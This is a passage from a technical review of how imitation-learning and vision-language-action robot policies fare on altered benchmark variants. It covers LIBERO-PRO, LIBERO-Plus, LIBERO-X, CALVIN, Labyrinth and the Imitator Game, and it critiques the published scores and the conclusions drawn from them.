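None of the methods improved performance on MatchRegions when the layout changed. When Chen and colleagues combined the same five methods with GAIL, the Layout scores on that task ranged from 0.11 to 0.15, compared with 0.17 for GAIL with augmentation alone.

*Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* (2025) still cites the 2020 results as showing that existing algorithms do not generalise beyond the demonstration variant. But the networks in both sets of experiments were small, had no prior training on other robots' data, and learned from five or ten demonstrations, so the scores don't establish how a large pretrained policy would do on the same variants.

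### X-MAGICAL: changing the robot instead

Several later papers used X-MAGICAL, a descendant of the benchmark with a different purpose. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with a single task, sweeping three pieces of debris into a zone. X-MAGICAL varies the robot's body, which can be a gripper or a short, medium or long stick. The best strategy depends on the body. A long stick can sweep up all three pieces at once, while a gripper has to fetch them separately, and the gripper's demonstrations take more than twice as many steps on average.

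XIRL learns to estimate progress on a task from an image, using videos of demonstrators with different bodies. This estimate then serves as the reward for training a robot with another body by trial and error. A MAGICAL policy, by contrast, gets no practice in the test variant, so good results on X-MAGICAL do not contradict the earlier failures.

Other researchers have since improved on XIRL in some conditions. *Learn what matters* (2022) reports better results for every pairing of bodies tested, with a method that uses a list of positions instead of images. The method in *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) scored 96.9 with the medium stick, compared with 88.1 for XIRL, but scored the same or slightly lower with the other two sticks. Both it and XIRL scored 100 with the long stick, so that part of the benchmark can no longer show which is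 better. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) used the suite to test whether videos of the three sticks could help train the gripper.

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) restored some of the benchmark's original purpose by adding a version of the arena whose appearance was randomised. The researchers learned a reward from three bodies in the plain version and trained the fourth body in the varied one, or the other way round, so the body and the arena's appearance changed together.

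All of this work except the 2023 study relied on competent demonstrations. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) included videos in which the robot did not finish the job. XIRL then performed poorly because it treats the last frame of each video as a success. Human judgements about which videos were better often helped, but the results were still worse than with good demonstrations alone.

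## Changing one feature at a time in robot manipulation tests

The MAGICAL policies were small networks that learned to push blocks from ten demonstrations. A VLA model may have billions of parameters and prior training on recordings from many robots, so it could plausibly cope better when someone moves the mug or repaints the kitchen. Researchers have tested this in much the same way, by keeping the task and changing one feature of the scene. An early example, *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay et al., 2024), tested five manipulation policies under 14 kinds of change. Single changes cut success by 30 to 50 per cent, and combined changes cut it by more than 75 per cent. Much of the later work modifies LIBERO, where most large policies already score close to 100 per cent.

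### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues took policies that other researchers had already trained on LIBERO and tested them on altered versions of the same 40 tasks. They made five kinds of change:

- *Object:* the objects have a different colour, size or appearance.
- *Position:* the objects start in other parts of the scene. According to *Harness VLA* (2026), they may also swap places, while the instruction stays the same.
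- *Wording:* the instruction is a paraphrase, such as "grab the bottle" instead of "pick up the bottle".
- *Task:* the instruction asks for something else, using only objects and actions that appear in the training data.
- *Background:* the task takes place in another of LIBERO's five built-in environments.

The policies were OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, a successor to π₀ with broader training. Each policy attempted every task 50 times. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates among the four suites. These averages were recalculated from the individual task results because a few of the published averages don't match those results.

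| Change | OpenVLA | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Object | 91–99% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Wording | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Background | 0–97% | 27–67% | 46–73% |
| Position | 0% | 0–2% | 8–38% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1–2% |

(The OpenVLA scores without any change are far above the 54 to 88 per cent that Jiang and colleagues list for it. Zhou and colleagues may have used an improved version called OpenVLA-OFT.)

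The collapse in performance from over 90 per cent to 0.0 per cent reported in the paper's abstract occurred with the position and task changes, but not with every change. Even then, π₀.₅ had some success with new positions. Changes to the objects' appearance or the wording made little difference. The effect of a new background depended heavily on the suite. OpenVLA succeeded 97 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Goal with a new background but failed every attempt on LIBERO-Object.

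The best position score was π₀.₅'s 38 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. All its successes there came from four tasks, on which it succeeded in 88 to 98 per cent of attempts, and it never succeeded on the other six. Over all four suites, it scored at least 88 per cent on seven tasks and zero on 25. Perhaps the rearrangement left the necessary movement almost unchanged in the successful tasks, or perhaps π₀.₅ is better at finding some objects than others. Both tasks that involve moving a wine bottle were among the four successes on LIBERO-Goal, which would fit either explanation.

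Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π₀ failed completely beyond about 0.2 units, while π₀.₅ still had some success up to about 0.4. LIBERO's simulator normally measures distance in metres, so these are probably 20 and 40 centimetres. Those are large shifts on a tabletop, larger than the "slightly different position" they warn about. Testing several distances is more useful than testing one, because a single test at 0.3 units would make π₀.₅ look clearly better than π₀, while one at 0.5 would make them look the same.

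#### What the robot did

When the researchers replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it or removed it, the robot's arm followed almost the same path as before. With the object gone, the arm still reached for where it had been. In another example, the robot had to put salad dressing in a basket, but the researchers had replaced the dressing with alphabet soup. The robot tried to pick up the soup. When they instead replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket.

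The nonsense instruction casts doubt on the high scores for rewording, since a policy that ignores the instruction will do equally well when it is paraphrased. In another example, a policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when instructed to do both in sequence. These are illustrative examples, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

#### Newer policies

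Position and task changes are still difficult. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports the LIBERO-PRO failure pattern in π₀.₅ and the newer GR00T-N1.7, using a corrected version of the evaluation. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that a policy not trained on the altered scenes scored 93 per cent with reworded instructions, 72 per cent with changed objects, 18 per cent with new positions and 21 per cent with new tasks.

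Those four scores average 51.1 per cent, close to the 53.4 per cent given there for π₀.₅. But in Zhou and colleagues' results, π₀.₅ scored about 96 per cent with changed objects and only 1 per cent with new tasks. The two policies therefore have different weaknesses, which the averages do not show.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change. The last column gives the policies' average fall in success rate, in percentage points.

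| Change | What varies | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The outside camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees | 62 |
| Robot start | The arm's joints begin at different angles | 60 |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the images | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position and angle for the target | 30 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
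| Language | Longer or more roundabout instructions | 25 |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor or table | 23 |

These averages give extra weight to one family of models, because five of the ten are OpenVLA or versions of it. The results for individual policies vary a great deal:

| Policy | Original | Camera | Robot start | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
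| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

A new background lowered π₀'s score by about 16 percentage points, while a new starting pose for the arm made it fail almost every time. Nobody can say how many degrees of camera movement are equivalent to a given thickness of fog, so the ranking of the changes depends partly on how severe the researchers made each one. The results therefore don't establish that robot policies can cope with changes in appearance but not in geometry, which is close to what Fei and colleagues conclude. They describe the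 changes as modest, but a camera that has swung 75 degrees around the table shows a very different scene.

The size and type of change may also explain why π₀ scored 70.4 per cent on layout here but almost never succeeded with objects in new positions in LIBERO-PRO. Many of the layout tests here only add extra objects. When the target does move, it keeps the spatial relations that identify it, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box stays beside it.

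After these tests, Fei and colleagues built a fixed benchmark from 14,000 altered tasks. They removed tasks that all or most of the policies could solve and adjusted the balance between types of change, which left 10,030. The best policy without extra training on altered scenes scored 69.6 per cent overall. *Libra-VLA* (2026) has since reported 79.5 per cent for a policy trained only on standard LIBERO, so the 2025 scores are no longer the best for such policies.

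### Why some scores held up

A high score on an altered test can have more than one cause, as the result with the nonsense instruction suggested. Fei and colleagues ran several more tests to find out why their policies were sensitive to some changes and not others.

#### Extra objects and moved targets

Fei and colleagues split the layout tests into those that added objects and those that moved the target. Extra objects barely affected five of the policies, including π₀ and UniVLA, but moving the target caused a much larger drop in performance. They conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was and did not really recognise it.

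That is plausible, especially given the LIBERO-PRO examples in which the arm reached for an object that was no longer there. But a policy might also recognise a moved object and then fail to reach it because the movement is unfamiliar. The robot-start results suggest that this is a serious possibility, since success fell by an average of 60 points when only the arm's starting pose changed. Telling the two explanations apart requires a record of where the gripper went.

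#### Blacked-out cameras

Several policies lost only about ten points when the lighting changed. To find out whether they were using the cameras at all, Fei and colleagues replaced every image with a black one. Success fell almost to zero. The policies were therefore not playing back a fixed list of actions, as in the MountainCar experiment, since a black image would have made no difference to that. (It does not follow that they understood the images. A policy that looks up the most similar recorded image would also be lost in the dark.)

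The researchers then blacked out only the outside camera and left the robot's wrist camera working. Three policies still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time. The wrist camera is close to the objects, and its view changes less with the lighting, which probably explains much of the resistance to lighting changes. OpenVLA-OFT scored 85.8 per cent under altered lighting with a wrist camera and 68.2 per cent without one.

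The wrist camera also helps explain the camera results, because only the outside camera moved in those tests. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7 per cent with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one.

#### Blank instructions and different targets

Rewording the instructions had the second-smallest average effect. To explain this, Fei and colleagues considered whether the policies interpreted the new wording correctly, relied on a few familiar words, or made little use of the instruction. Reliance on familiar words seemed unlikely because some rewordings removed them. For example, one version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" began "propel the flat surface used for holding food".

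To test the third explanation, researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, and success fell nearly to zero. The robot usually carried out the original task instead. When asked for butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

Given the new request, the robot still competently moved the old target, so it was ignoring the instruction rather than confused by it. This is why rewording the instruction had little effect on its performance in these tasks.

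It would be wrong to infer that the policies always ignore language. *LangForce* (2026) compares a full VLA model with a version that received only images:

| Suite | Full model | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, the scene usually reveals which task the robot has to do. In LIBERO-Goal, where the ten tasks share a scene, the model without instructions did about as well as guessing. The full model scored 97.4 per cent, so it must have used the instruction at least to tell the tasks apart.

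Fei and colleagues' detailed results fit this explanation. In the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0 per cent with reworded instructions on LIBERO-Object but 53.2 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. For seven of the ten policies, LIBERO-Goal was the suite where rewording led to the lowest score. (Their statement that a blank instruction caused a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long is harder to explain, since on LIBERO-Goal a policy with no instruction should have to guess.)

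A good test of whether a policy follows instructions therefore needs a scene in which more than one instruction makes sense. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives policies alternative instructions in the original LIBERO scenes. The paper reports that policies often repeat familiar behaviour and choose objects that were common in training, whatever the instruction.

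### Changing two features at once

A household robot may face a new camera position and a new tablecloth at the same time. Fei and colleagues measured whether two changes together reduce performance more than their separate effects would suggest, using a quantity they call the *compositionality gap*.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Imagine running all four conditions equally often and keeping only the successful runs. The gap is the covariance between the two changes in those runs:

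Δ = P(both | success) − P(first | success) × P(second | success).

Here "first" means that the first change is present, with or without the second. If S is the sum of the four success rates, this simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / S².

The gap is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. It is negative if the two changes together remove more successes than they would in that case. It can be positive if, for example, both changes cause failures from the same few awkward starting positions, so adding the second causes few new failures.

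OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3 per cent of the time with camera changes and 85.8 per cent with background changes. If its success rate with no change was 97.1 per cent, as in the main results, a gap of zero would imply about 50.6 per cent with both changes. The measured rate was 37.7 per cent, so Δ is about −0.016. Dividing by S² makes Δ look tiny, but it represents a shortfall of 13 percentage points.

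The researchers tested all 15 pairs of six changes, leaving out language because its scores were misleading. They ran each condition 2,000 times. For every pair, the policy scored lower than the product of its two single-change scores, and the gap was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for 12 pairs. With 15 tests, a few results could reach that level by chance, but five pairs would remain significant even after a strict correction for this. Multiplying single-change scores would therefore overstate this policy's robustness.

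Fei and colleagues conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", but they base this on one policy, and another might have a different pattern of gaps. The experiment does show that testing one feature at a time can miss a large part of the problem.

#### Adding changes in stages

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus for mostly treating each type of change separately and not becoming harder in a systematic way. Their benchmark has five levels, each adding to the one before: small shifts in position, larger shifts, rearranged objects, unfamiliar or confusing objects, and reworded instructions.

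They trained five policies on a new set of 2,520 demonstrations. The best, π₀.₅, succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time at the first level and 18.0 per cent at the fifth. These are the average scores of all five policies:

| Level | Change added | Average success | Share of previous level's success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts | 39.4% | – |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6% | 25% |
| 3 | Rearranged objects | 17.0% | 43% |
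| 4 | Unfamiliar or confusing objects | 11.5% | 32% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 28% |

Rewording removed a slightly larger share of the remaining successes than the larger shifts in position did, although it lowered the average by only 3.3 points and the shifts lowered it by 9.8. The average was already down to 11.5 before the rewording. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as modest because of the small drop in points.

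The staged design comes closer to what a robot might meet in a real home, but makes it harder to tell which change lowered the score. By the fifth level, the robot faces reworded instructions in a rearranged scene with unfamiliar objects, so the final drop does not measure the effect of rewording alone. The low scores at the first level are also hard to compare with ordinary LIBERO scores, because the tasks and demonstrations differ and the robot has only 10 per cent more time than a person takes on average.

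### Tests inside the training range

Jiang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. The altered scenes lie outside LIBERO's training data, so a fall in the score may show only that the policy generalises poorly, not that it has overfitted to the benchmark's test.

The objection matters more for some conclusions than for others. Someone buying a household robot wants to know what happens when the sink moves, and poor generalisation is a good reason not to buy the robot. But Zhou and colleagues also claim that scores above 90 per cent largely reflect "rote memorization", which a drop in scores outside the training range cannot establish by itself. The tests with removed objects and nonsense instructions are better evidence, because the robot carries on with its old behaviour.

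Jiang and colleagues therefore kept their own changes inside the range of the training data. This let them look for sample overfitting (to the particular test cases) and distribution overfitting (to the narrow range those cases come from).

#### Redrawing the starting states

Drawing new starting states for LIBERO had almost no effect. π₀.₅'s success rate, for example, fell from 97.6 to 97.4 per cent, and the differences for all three policies are small enough to be chance. The high scores therefore accurately measure success under LIBERO's usual conditions, but they are little evidence of success under other conditions.

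This checks only for sample overfitting. The training positions in LIBERO vary so little that moving the objects noticeably means going outside the training data. CALVIN is more useful here because its training data include many block positions that the official test never uses.

#### New block positions in CALVIN

Jiang and colleagues sampled new block positions from CALVIN's training range and changed nothing else. For comparison, they kept the official positions but sampled new sequences of five instructions.

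| Policy | Tasks completed, official test | New instruction sequences | New block positions | Share lost with new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 21% |

New sequences changed the scores by about 0.1 at most, far less than new positions did. The share of runs in which X-VLA completed all five tasks fell from 70.9 to 45.9 per cent. The official score therefore overstates how well these policies handle positions that their training covered.

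The cause is less certain. Developers may have chosen methods and settings that happened to suit the fixed positions, or the fixed positions may simply be easier, with blocks within comfortable reach and not too close together. Jiang and colleagues point out that the later policies had larger drops, which might suggest that the field has gradually tuned its methods to the test. But the later policies also started with higher scores, and all three policies lost between a fifth and a quarter of their original score. That is roughly what we would expect if the new positions were harder for every policy.

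These policies were trained in three table scenes and tested in a fourth. The test combined familiar block positions with a new scene, so some of the drop could still come from weak generalisation.

#### Three changes to a stacking task

In SimplerEnv's stacking task, a robot arm has to put a green block on a yellow one. The official test uses 24 fixed starting states. Jiang and colleagues ran each state 12 times for a baseline, then tried three changes, with 288 runs per policy for each. The changes were asking for yellow on green, starting the blocks on top of other blocks, and randomising the block positions and the arm's initial pose.

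| Test | CogACT | InternVLA-M1 | X-VLA | Dexbotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.8% | 25.3% | 59.7% | 44.8% |
| Reversed colours | 9.7% | 16.0% | 53.1% | 47.6% |
| Raised blocks | 22.2% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| Random positions and pose | 10.8% | 16.0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |

(Some baselines are lower than the published scores because all four policies had to finish within the standard limit of 60 steps.)

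Six of the 12 drops were clearly larger than zero, and they differed between the weaker and stronger policies. The two weaker policies did worse when the colours were reversed or the positions were random. The two stronger ones still did fairly well under those changes but succeeded much less often when the blocks were raised. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may learn to act as if every block is on the table. An overall score for the three changes would not have shown this difference, since all four policies became worse on average.

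The evidence that these changes stay within the training range is stronger for some changes than for others. The training data contain 41 demonstrations of green on yellow and 30 of yellow on green, so the two colour orders are almost equally familiar. For the raised blocks, the evidence is mainly that words such as "tower" appear in the instructions. This shows that the robots sometimes worked with stacks, but not how often they had to lift a block from the top of one. The large drop for the two stronger policies may therefore be partly a failure to generalise. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 12 runs from the same starting state as independent.

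## When the new setting calls for different behaviour

If the owner of the household robot repaints the kitchen, the robot should move exactly as it did before, but if the owner moves the sink, the robot will drop the mug on the floor by repeating its old movements. A benchmark's average score may combine these two kinds of change, even though a policy should ignore the first and respond to the second.

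*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction by defining three kinds of change. A change is *visual* if it alters the images the robot receives at the start, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioural* if it alters the actions an expert would take. Repainting an object is only a visual change. Moving a sink is both visual and behavioural, as is rearranging the blocks in MAGICAL's Layout and CountPlus variants. Making a mug heavier without altering its appearance is only behavioural.

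They tested three VLA models on a real robot arm, using four basic tasks and 55 altered versions. The models generally performed better under purely visual changes than under behavioural ones, although a new camera angle was an exception. Performance on one category of change was also a poor predictor of performance on another. Across models, results on different visual changes had an average correlation of 0.84, while results on changes from different categories had an average correlation of 0.02. These correlations are rough because they come from only a few models.

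### Why learning to ignore a change is not enough

Augmentation, as Toyer and colleagues used it, alters the recorded images and keeps the recorded actions. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, spell out the assumption behind this. Write a camera image as g(x, η), where x is the state of the task, such as the positions of the robot and the mug, and η is everything irrelevant, such as the lighting. If a\* is the expert's action, the method requires that

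a\*( g(x, η) ) = a\*( g(x, η′) ).

The recorded action is then still correct for the altered image, so nobody has to demonstrate the task again. But if an engineer digitally moves the mug 20 centimetres to the left and keeps the recorded action, x has changed and the action is wrong. Training on the altered image then teaches the robot to reach for the mug's old position. A policy that had learned to ignore the mug's position completely would miss.

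This kind of training pairs the recorded actions with more images, but only for states the demonstrator visited, so it adds no information about what to do in a new state.

Adding altered clips to the training data can work very well when the same actions still apply. D'urso and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and stacking cubes, and tested them in 22 altered scenes with different lighting, backgrounds, stray objects or a cloth under the cubes. The policies succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in the original scenes, but averaged only 30 per cent for passing and 32 per cent for stacking in the altered ones. After further training that included 20 altered clips for passing and 30 for stacking, those averages rose to 96 and 76 per cent. The researchers had to choose the alterations by hand so that the old actions still applied. A thick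 enough cloth would raise the cube and require a different grasp.

They selected the clips by measuring how much the policy's action shifted when only η changed. Scenes that caused larger shifts also tended to cause more failures. When the new setting calls for different behaviour, however, a small shift in action can be a bad sign. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, the arm followed almost the same path even after researchers moved the object it was supposed to pick up.

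#### Changing the action along with the image

Another approach is to transform the image and the action together. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pix2Act*, call this *equivariant* augmentation, and call it *invariant* augmentation when the action stays fixed. Their policy predicts the paths of four points on the gripper as seen by two cameras mounted beside it. If training rotates a camera image by 30 degrees, it also rotates the paths in that image by 30 degrees. In symbols, the policy π should satisfy

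π(g·o) = g·π(o)

for any such rotation g of an image o.

*Action Map Policy* (2026) uses a similar technique. Removing it lowered success on three simulated tasks from 90 to 58 per cent, from 88 to 62 and from 78 to 66. The technique rotates the image and the path together, which shows the original movement as it would look from a tilted camera but adds no new movements in the room. Huang and colleagues note that the three-dimensional action stays the same, and suggest that the benefit comes from making the policy respond to details near the gripper.

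Some methods produce new movements by cutting a demonstration into segments that each involve one object, then shifting the object and the segment together. If the mug moves ten centimetres to the left, so does the grasp. *Decompose and Reorganize* (2026) warns that differences between such synthetic data and real data may accumulate in more complex tasks. These methods also depend on an engineer knowing how the movement should change. Shifting the grasp works for a mug that has moved, but it isn't enough when the robot has to get around a new cupboard or when there is only a bowl.

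### Labyrinth

A maze is a convenient test of adaptation because a single new wall can block the old route without changing the goal. Gavenski and Rodrigues, who had shown that replaying one recording could solve MountainCar, built their Labyrinth benchmark on this idea. The policy receives an image of the whole maze, with its position marked by a green diamond, the start in red and the goal in blue. It moves one tile at a time, and if it hits a wall, it stays in place and wastes a step. Optional versions add a locked door with a key, add fragile ice tiles, or restrict the view.

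The software represents each maze as a graph, with tiles as nodes and open passages as edges. It computes a short code, or hash, from each maze's structure and rejects duplicates, so the training, validation and test sets have no mazes in common. It can also find every route to the goal, so researchers know the best action on every tile. In Hopper or an Atari game, it is practically impossible to work out the best action in most states.

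The main experiment used 100 mazes per set, each five by five tiles. The start was always at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, and the demonstrations followed a shortest route.

Gavenski and Rodrigues compared BC, DAgger and GAIL with three other methods. BCO and IUPE are given the demonstrator's states but not the actions, and learn from practice which action leads from one state to the next. SQIL uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for demonstrated steps. Methods that practised could do so only in the training mazes. The last two columns of the table come from separate tests that kept the walls but moved the start, or both the start and the goal.

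| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes | New start | New start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37% | 6% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 2% | 3% | 73% | 0% |
| SQIL | 4% | 1% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

No method solved more than 5 per cent of the test mazes. DAgger's extra labels from the expert made little difference, which is unsurprising because they covered only the training mazes. IUPE solved 21 per cent of the validation mazes, which is odd because those were as new to it as the test mazes. If the researchers kept whichever version of IUPE did best in validation, sample overfitting could explain the gap between its validation and test scores.

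#### The reruns

BC also failed in almost two thirds of the mazes it had trained on, so its low test score is weak evidence of overfitting. Gavenski and Rodrigues therefore trained BC for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 1,000. They also tried it with ResNet-18, a stronger image network.

| Version of BC | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| Ten times longer training | 100% | 41% | 34% |
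| ResNet-18 | 100% | 56% | 53% |

Longer training alone raised the test score from 2 to 34 per cent, with the same demonstrations and network. Undertraining therefore explains a good part of the original failure. The first table is also a poor guide to which method is best, because both new versions of BC beat all six original results and the other five methods were not retested with the same changes.

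The gap between training and test scores is misleading here as well. It was larger for the ResNet version of BC (47 percentage points) than for the original (35), even though the ResNet version solved about half the new mazes and the original solved almost none.

Gavenski and Rodrigues nevertheless deny that BC learned to navigate. They argue that a better image network helps the policy recognise which action fits a picture, but a policy that understood the task would do well in all three sets. They also looked at which training pictures the networks in the main experiment treated as most similar to a new one. For the methods that rely mainly on supervised learning, these tended to be pictures with similar walls around the agent, even if the agent was elsewhere in the maze.

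A success rate of 53 per cent falls well short of general navigation, since a simple search program can solve every maze. But the policy may be closer than this score suggests. Crossing a five-by-five maze takes at least eight moves. If each move is correct with probability p, and any mistake ruins the run, the success rate is p⁸. A success rate of 53 per cent implies p ≈ 0.92, and 2 per cent implies p ≈ 0.61. This is only a rough model, because some mistakes are recoverable and many routes are longer. However, a policy that always takes its highest-rated action can't recover from walking into a wall, because the picture stays the same and the policy selects the same action again. Because the best actions in Labyrinth are known, researchers could measure the share of correct moves directly, which would be more informative than the share of mazes solved.

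#### Smaller mazes and new goals

In four-by-four mazes there was almost no gap between training and test. BC, DAgger, GAIL and BCO all solved between 33 and 37 per cent of the mazes in each of the three sets. The scores were low even in training, where the policies failed in about two thirds of the mazes. The similar scores may mean all four methods learned something like a default route up and to the right, which works in about a third of small mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out that small mazes with different walls often share the same route to the goal.

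The most severe result came from the test with a new start and goal, where every method failed in every five-by-five maze. Gavenski and Rodrigues attribute this to the change in the actions required. The demonstrations consist mainly of moves up and to the right, while the new routes use all four directions about equally. The policies may instead have learned to head for the top right corner, where the blue tile always was in training, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know where the agents went when they failed. The improved versions of BC might have done better, but there are no results for them on this test.

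### The Imitator Game

In Labyrinth the goal is always a blue tile, but a household robot may have to recognise the same purpose in very different circumstances. For example, it may have seen someone fill a cup from a teapot but have only a tap. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) test this in *The Imitator Game*. They show a robot a video of a person doing a task, then put the robot in a scene with one of four levels of difference from the video.

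| Level | The robot's scene | Example | What the robot can still copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects in the same places | Same teapot and cup | The movement |
| L1 | Same objects, rearranged | The cup is on the other side of the table | The final state of the objects |
| L2 | Different objects of the same kind | A glass teapot and a mug with a handle | The task |
| L3 | A different kind of object for the same purpose | A tap instead of a teapot | The purpose |

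The layout counts as unchanged if the movement in the video would still work, so L1 always requires different behaviour. L2 requires it only in some cases. If a glass cup replaces a ceramic one of the same shape, the robot only has to ignore the new appearance. If a mug with a handle replaces the cup, the robot may need a different grasp. The main results combine the two cases.

#### Data, models and scoring

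The accompanying dataset, IG-10K, pairs videos of people with robot recordings at all four levels. It has about 11,700 real pairs and 10,000 simulated ones, covering more than 50 tasks in settings such as homes, restaurants and laboratories. A few tasks have no L3 version because a substitute would be dangerous or make no sense.

Zhou and colleagues adapted nine existing models into 15 variants by combining three of the models with each of three video encoders. The four VLA models, including OpenVLA and π₀.₅, received a detailed written description of the video. The other five, XSkill, UniSkill, ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, used the video itself. XSkill and UniSkill are designed to identify skills that people and robots share. The researchers trained only the parts that produce actions and kept the large vision and language components fixed.

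In simulation, a program checked whether each run succeeded. In a pouring task, for example, enough liquid had to reach the cup without too much spilling. People also scored the simulated runs, and only people scored the runs on the real robot. Ten volunteers watched the human video beside two robot runs, without knowing the level or which models they were watching. They judged whether each run succeeded, rated its imitation from 0 to 10, and chose the better run. In simulation, the human and automatic success rates correlated at about 0.86.

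#### Results by level

The main results by level come from real-robot tests on five tasks that were not in the main training set. The researchers fine-tuned each model on ten demonstrations of each task before testing.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
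| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance is stable up to L2 and drops sharply at L3, and that the decisive barrier is using a different kind of object for the same purpose. This describes XSkill well, but XSkill accounts for about two thirds of the average fall between L2 and L3. ACT's performance did not fall, and the other two models' drops are small enough that they could be due to chance, with about 75 trials per figure.

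It is also doubtful whether L3 tested the ability to work out a substitution. The robots received the same amount of training at every level, and each task had just one substitution per level, so they had apparently practised with the substitute object before the test. In the teapot example, a robot that had already seen demonstrations with the tap would not have to work out that a tap will do. Its lower score might only mean that a tap is harder to operate.

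Tests without fine-tuning are more relevant to this question. In those tests, the real robots' average success was 21 per cent at L0, 21 at L1, 17 at L2 and 22 at L3. With scores this low, other failures could be hiding a drop at L3, but the results don't support the idea of a special barrier there.

The simulated results have a different pattern. After fine-tuning, average success was 58 per cent at L0, 55 at L1, 37 at L2 and 54 at L3. Zhou and colleagues explain that the simulated L2 scenes also changed which arm the robot had to use, while the substitute objects at L3 could often be handled much as before. If so, the robots had trouble when they had to move differently, and a new kind of object mattered less when the old strategy still worked. This fits the distinction between visual and behavioural changes better than it fits a steady increase in difficulty from L0 to L3.

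#### Unseen tasks and ten demonstrations

According to the paper's abstract, every model falls below 13 per cent on unseen tasks without fine-tuning. This applies only to the simulated tests, where the best model's score rounded to 13 per cent, but on the real robot XSkill reached 29 per cent according to the human judges. π₀.₅ stayed at about 4 per cent however many tasks it had trained on, perhaps because it received a description instead of the video.

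The next table shows success in simulation on the unseen tasks for five of the 15 variants. "Pretraining" means training on the paired recordings of other tasks.

| Model | Pretraining only | Ten demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 3% | 21% | 67% |
| XSkill | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| π₀.₅ | 9% | 80% | 85% |
| ACT, with the DINOv2 encoder | 2% | 76% | 84% |
| RDT-1B | 7% | 35% | 21% |

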